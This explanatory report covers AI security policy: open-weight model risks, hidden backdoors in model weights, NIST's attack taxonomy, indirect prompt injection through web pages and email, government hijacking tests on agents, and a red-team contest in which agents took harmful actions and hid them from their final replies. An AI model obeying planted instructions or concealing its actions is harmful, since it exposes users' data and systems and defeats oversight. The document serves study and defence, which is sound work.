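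Some defenders of open models have also overstated the models' capabilities. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading US models at about a fifth of the cost. CAISI found a gap that small on some mathematics tests, but the best US model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 in exploit development.

Critics of open release start from the fact that it cannot be undone. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) assumes that the usual protections often fail after release, but looks for rules that would preserve the benefits of openness.

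Hamin and Scott's proposal to test the most capable models before release, whether open or closed, partly answers this objection because it would give a government the chance to act in time to make a difference. Testing would help less with a model that became dangerous only after someone retrained it or connected it to better tools.

### AI inside larger systems

Many of the consequences of using AI depend on the software around the model, so the August 2024 brief covers whole systems, such as a model with a code interpreter that runs what it writes, or one that looks up documents before answering. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, had found that language models were better at finding such flaws when they had access to tools. Testing a model alone can therefore underestimate what it will do in a product.

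Hamin, Lin and Herr organize the brief around "drivers", factors that make a benefit or a harm more likely. Some drivers do both. A model that finds software flaws helps both programmers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. Cheap, open models help small companies and volunteer programmers, but their misuse is harder to prevent. The authors doubt that policy can separate the good effects from the bad in such cases, and suggest helping defenders adopt the tools before attackers do.

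Trust is another factor, because a model saves little time if a person has to check everything it does, but its mistakes go straight into the product or the network if nobody checks. How much checking is enough depends on the job, so a model might be good enough to help with a web page but not to write encryption software.

The brief cites an experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues at Stanford, who gave one group of programmers an AI assistant and had another work without one. On an encryption task, 3 percent of the assisted group wrote a secure solution, compared with 22 percent of the others. Within the assisted group, those who trusted the tool less were more likely to write secure code, and secure answers tended to include more edits to the AI's suggestions. The experiment used an early generation of assistants, and Hamin, Lin and Herr expected later ones to be different. It is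 weak evidence about the models of 2026, but programmers can still trust a better tool more than it deserves.

The danger grows when a model can take actions. A company might let a model read its customer database or install updates across its network, and an attacker could then hijack the model through a web page. Hamin, Lin and Herr warn that companies may keep giving models more responsibility until one fails badly. They describe this as an AI version of the Peter Principle, the idea that organizations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do.

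They recommend testing a model for the particular job it will do, measuring its accuracy, its resistance to manipulation and how easily people can review its decisions. They also identify some measures that would help defenders without helping attackers much, such as requiring labels on AI-generated imitations of people and teaching businesses about the risks. They suggest making the companies that build AI systems bear more of the cost of using them safely, and they see AI as a chance to settle the old dispute over software liability sooner.

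### What carries over from open-source software

Hamin does not seem to have written specifically about AI models as supply-chain components. The brief supports treating a model as one part of a larger system, but it does not explain how to check where that part came from. Her earlier work on open-source software is about ordinary code. *Avoiding the Success Trap* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2023), which she co-authored, argued that the largest users of open-source software should take responsibility for much of its risk, and that governments should fund it as infrastructure.

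Jack Cable and Aeva Black, who led open-source security work at CISA, applied such lessons to AI in a 2024 piece, *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. One lesson concerns repositories, the sites where programmers download ready-made packages of code. Five large repositories were already taking steps in line with a set of security principles, and Cable and Black wanted sites that distribute models and training data to work toward them too.

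The danger is familiar from ordinary software. In the 2025 "Shai-Hulud" attack, intruders took over a handful of popular packages and reached thousands of other projects through routine updates, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (WiredGov, 2026), reprinted from the British defense think tank RUSI.

Provenance, a record of where each component came from, also applies to AI. In software, this is often a "bill of materials" that lists everything in a product. For AI, it would also have to name the original model, the data used to retrain it and the code that loads it. Even for ordinary software, only 20 percent of organizations use such lists, according to Dark Reading (2025). A proposal in War on the Rocks would have the Commerce Department require provenance documents from model repositories, along with automatic scans for known signs of tampering.

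Digital signatures on model weights, like those on any other file, let a user check that a download is exactly what the publisher released, but not whether the model was safe to begin with.

The argument for public funding applies less well to open models than to open-source software. Volunteers maintain a lot of the open-source software that large companies depend on, but strong open models can come from large companies themselves. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026. Public money would help more if it went to smaller developers, shared testing tools and the code around the models, which is roughly what Hamin and Scott wanted to fund.

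### Weights cannot be read like source code

Model weights are billions of numbers, and in general nobody can work out from them why a model behaves as it does, whereas a programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and propose a fix. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compare Meta's Llama releases to a program without its source code. Users can adjust the weights, but they cannot retrain the model from scratch or change its basic design without the training data.

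This weakens two practices that open-source software relies on. One is the pull request, in which an outsider offers a correction for the project to merge. Developers can hardly merge a correction to a model with confidence when nobody can predict how it will affect the rest of the model. The other is the fork, in which a group copies a project and develops it independently. Apple built the core of its operating systems by forking open-source code, but a company with only Llama's weights could not use them to build a successor. If the company finds a deep flaw, it may have to wait for Meta to fix it, much like the customer of a closed model.

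Outsiders can still attack an open model as often as they like and publish what they find, which is more than most developers of closed models allow. They can find a model's failures more easily than they can explain them.

The same limitation makes deliberate sabotage difficult to find. An attacker could train a model to behave normally until a particular input triggers a hidden backdoor. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) recommends existing protections, such as encryption, wherever they are sufficient, but says such backdoors need new ones. A list of components might show which model a product uses, and a valid signature might confirm that nobody altered the model after release, but neither would reveal the backdoor.

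Cable and Black are more optimistic about such hidden flaws than about deliberate misuse, because the company running the model wants to avoid the flaws too. They suggest that developers train on public data, or in a way that others can verify. They think developers who publish a model's weights but withhold its training data should be responsible for making sure the model's outputs are safe.

That would be demanding for a small developer and hard to reconcile with the lighter burdens that Hamin and Scott proposed. It also differs from ordinary open-source practice, in which developers usually offer their code "as is" and users accept the risk. That arrangement is easier to defend when users can inspect what they are getting.

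Testing can fill part of the gap. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than US models to follow an attacker's planted instructions, while none of the public attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2. Both models have open weights, so a company choosing between them would learn more from those results than from knowing that the models are open. But buyers may not have focused much on security. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by more than 1,000 percent in 2025 by the time CAISI published its DeepSeek findings, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

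## Government work on attacks against AI systems and agents

Hamin is named on two documents about attacks on AI systems: a taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025, and the March 2026 paper by Dziemian and colleagues on a public hacking competition. She was probably at the institute in January 2025, when it published a post about tests on AI agents, but the post is credited only to "Technical Staff", and no public source shows whether she worked on it.

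The taxonomy's second edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has six authors: Hamin, Xander Davies of the UK institute, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, and Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco. The last four also wrote the first edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). According to NIST, the second edition restructured the part on generative AI. All six authors state that they contributed equally, so no passage can be attributed to Hamin specifically. The guidance is voluntary.

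### How the taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues separate generative AI from predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts things, as a spam filter does. They then sort attacks on each type by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge of the system.

Attackers can corrupt what a model learns during training or manipulate the finished model after deployment. They may want to stop other people from using the system (availability), make it produce what they want (integrity) or extract private information (privacy). With generative AI, they may also want to get around the owner's restrictions (misuse). Their knowledge of the system ranges from complete, in "white-box" attacks, to only what they can learn by using it as an ordinary customer, in "black-box" attacks. Few real attackers know everything, but researchers study white-box attacks to see how well a defense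 holds up in the worst case.

The main attacks on generative AI differ mostly in what the attacker controls:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | When it happens | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Training | A coding assistant that suggests insecure code |
| Model poisoning | A model that others will download and build on | Before the victim adopts it | A hidden backdoor that survives further training |
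| Direct prompting | The attacker's own requests | Use | A jailbreak, or a leak of the developer's private instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document, email or web page that the system reads | Use | A false summary, stolen data or a hijacked agent |

Data poisoning is easier than it sounds because publishers often distribute a training set as a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the domains and replace the files there. The publisher can counter this by releasing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which downloaders can check against their copy.

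Attackers can use full access to an open-weight model to develop direct prompting attacks that defeat its safeguards, and some of those attacks also work on closed models. Open release could therefore put closed models at risk even if nobody misuses the open model itself.

Unlike the other attacks on a finished model, indirect prompt injection often harms the person using the system. The attacker is a third party who never uses the system directly and needs very little access, since almost anyone can send an email or post a comment.

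Vassilev and colleagues describe an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the action the model chooses, and puts the result into the next prompt. An agent is vulnerable to most of the same attacks as a chatbot, but an attack can also make it take actions such as running the attacker's code or sending out files. The researchers wrote in 2025 that security research on agents was still at an early stage.

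### Defenses without guarantees

Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority over others, mark untrusted text before the model reads it, or use a second model to look for attacks. Vassilev and colleagues say that none of these defenses gives full protection. The second model can also be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

Defenses also have theoretical limits. Common machine learning methods lack the proofs of security under stated conditions that much of modern cryptography has. One result cited in the taxonomy shows that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behavior. Training that makes the behavior rarer without removing it therefore cannot rule out such a prompt. But the result doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find, and a defense that makes the search difficult enough will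 still stop many attackers. For the same reason, Vassilev and colleagues consider testing worthwhile even though it cannot prove a system safe.

They recommend that people who propose a defense try hard to break it, because many defenses have looked strong until someone invented a new attack. Above all, they suggest designing applications on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. A company might use one model to read untrusted documents and another, with different permissions, to take actions. They deliberately leave open how much risk an organization should accept.

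*Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from Congress's audit office, GAO, says that NIST and others have found that no AI system "can be fully secured". The briefing lists the taxonomy as a reference, but the taxonomy is slightly more cautious. It says that current defenses are incomplete and that full robustness may be mathematically impossible without further assumptions.

### How a web page can hijack an agent

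Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize a recipe from a website, and the site's owner has added a line telling any AI that reads the page to write its summary as a poem. If the agent returns a poem, the owner has hijacked it. The poem is harmless, but the same method could make an agent with email access forward private messages.

The attack works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the web page as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates commands from material to be read. The taxonomy compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a command into a form and the database behind it runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. Training can teach a model to prioritize the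 developer's instructions over a web page's, but this is a learned tendency that a cleverly enough written page may overcome.

Hamin and Scott mentioned this kind of hijacking in February 2024, mainly as a problem for deciding who is liable. The institute later tried to measure it.

### The AgentDojo tests

CAISI's January 2025 post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and while doing it the agent encounters data containing an attack that directs it to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

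The staff chose an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. The staff then worked with testers from the UK institute to develop new attacks for this model. They wrote the attacks using a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on a separate set, so the result would not depend on attacks tailored to the tasks used for scoring. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

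The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they were not designed for. This suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent is working in.

The 11 percent figure measured resistance to attacks that were already public, so the developer could have prepared for them. A company that relied on it would have badly underestimated its exposure to anyone willing to write a new attack. The 81 percent figure is only one result for one model, now two years old, and does not show the rates for models of late 2026. But the problem with fixed tests applies to newer models too.

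CAISI also added three kinds of more serious task: running an untrusted program on the user's computer, sending out user data in bulk, and sending personalized phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with all three. CAISI published its additions so that others could use them.

It then compared five attacker tasks:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
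- forwarding a two-factor login code
- sending phishing emails to the people the user was meeting that day
- stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but the rate varied a lot by task. Running the malicious program succeeded often and could do great damage, because it gives the attacker a way into the computer for other attacks. File theft succeeded much less often, but a single success would do far more harm than a stray email. An average gives these outcomes equal weight, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. Hamin and Scott made a similar argument in 2024, when they asked testers to report results for each phase of an attack.

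### Why 25 attempts did not reach 100 percent

A model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work on another try. When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

That is a large increase, but much less than chance alone would produce. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 25 would be

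1 − (1 − 0.57)^25 = 1 − 0.43^25

The last term is less than one in a billion, so the attacks would almost always succeed. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty lowers the expected figure, but not enough unless the attacks almost never work in some cases. Even an attack with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt would have about a 93 percent chance of working at least once in 25 attempts.

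So the attempts cannot have been independent, each with roughly the average chance of success. Some cases must be easy for the attacker and others almost impossible. For example, both figures would fit if attacks never succeeded in a fifth of the cases and succeeded about 71 percent of the time in the rest, though the actual success rates no doubt vary more from case to case.

A one-attempt test understates the risk when an attacker can easily retry, as with email. Testers can't calculate the risk over many attempts from the one-attempt average, so they have to repeat the attacks and measure it. The 80 percent success rate is also not an upper limit, because the staff repeated the same attacks. An attacker who had failed 25 times would probably try something else, and the jump from 11 to 81 percent shows how much a new attack can raise the success rate.

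### The 2025 competition

A few testers can think of only a limited number of attacks, so the next step was to recruit more people. In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes, or about 3 percent of attempts, and every model was hijacked at least once.

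Hamin is one of the paper's three authors from CAISI, none of whom is among its four lead contributors. According to the paper's note on contributions, CAISI and the UK institute gave feedback on the scoring, the scenarios and the writing. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI describes its part as contributing to the "analysis methodology". Gray Swan hosted the contest and wrote the paper, so it is best read as Gray Swan's research with government advice.

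The contest had 41 scenarios for agents that use business tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Most users read only that reply, and the full log of an agent's actions is often too long to check. A program verified the action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it.

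The success rates therefore exclude attacks that worked but were not concealed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5 percent. It took the harmful action in roughly 16 percent of attempts, and about half of those also passed the concealment test. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5 percent. Participants succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

More capable models were not reliably safer. A model's score on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with how often attacks on it succeeded, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Kimi succeeded a little over half as often as attacks on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

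They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. That points to a weakness in how models in general learn to follow instructions, which may be hard for a single developer to fix.

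The 0.5 percent success rate may understate the risk because it includes every failed experiment by every participant, including beginners, whereas a real attacker would experiment first and then use whatever worked. Attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time when the researchers reran them. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

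### Do contests predict real attacks?

There are good reasons to doubt that attacks would succeed as often in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would have to guess or find out. The organizers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that may help them resist attacks. The coding scenarios, which drew on records of real coding sessions, had the lowest success rate of the three groups, at 2.5 percent compared with 4.8 percent for business tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this may be because the coding scenarios were more realistic.

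A more basic problem is that these contests test models, while companies use whole systems. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a reply to a CAISI request for comments, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) argue that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks. A coding agent that reads only a company's own files is much less exposed to attacks than an agent that serves customers, browses the web and opens attachments. The damage an attack can do depends on whether the agent can send money or delete data, and whether a person has to approve those actions first.

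Dziemian and colleagues accept much of this and call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single-turn attack. That bound holds only in some respects, because participants had one turn per attack and could not adapt to the agent's response partway through, as a patient attacker might. Vassilev and colleagues warn that tests can miss weaknesses that people with more time, money or luck would find.

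Researchers have also hijacked real products. The competition paper cites security researcher Johann Rehberger's demonstrations against Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. These demonstrations show that the weakness exists outside simulations, but they don't measure how often criminals exploit it.

The contest rates poorly predict how often a company's agent will be hijacked. They are more useful for comparing models, because most models faced a similar number of participants and the ranking stayed fairly stable. They also support the taxonomy's advice to design systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, since no model resisted every attack.

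Later contests may settle more of this. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The report also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on "production agent harnesses", the software that surrounds a model in products people use. The bounty's results would be much more directly relevant to the objection.

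### Agent standards since February 2026

CAISI publishes its standards work under the institution's name, so this work is not evidence of Hamin's own views. It began with a request for information on agent security in January 2026. NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, according to FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026). According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), CAISI leads the initiative, which supports standards written by industry, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity.

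The government spent the first months mostly gathering opinions. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) listed March deadlines for replies to the request and for submissions to a series of listening sessions, and an April deadline for comments on a concept paper about agent identity.

Identity here means a way for other systems to tell which agent they are dealing with and what it may do. Hayum and colleagues note that Google's Agent2Agent protocol secures the connection between two agents but provides no information about who built the other agent or which model it runs. They want CAISI to help develop open standards for agent identity. NIST staff have since written about the subject on the agency's cybersecurity blog, in *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

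Better identity checks would help investigators trace what an agent did and make it easier to limit what each agent can access. They would not stop hijacking, because a hijacked agent keeps its valid credentials.

The most concrete guidance so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST's CAISI published with the National Security Agency and CISA in October 2026. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, and covers preparing for, detecting, containing and reporting incidents in which an agent oversteps its limits. Its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, and so excludes hijacking. Some of the practices would still help with hijacking, such as monitoring for unexpected activity and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. But CAISI does not yet seem to have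 published a standard for how well an agent should resist planted instructions, or for how a developer should prove that it does.
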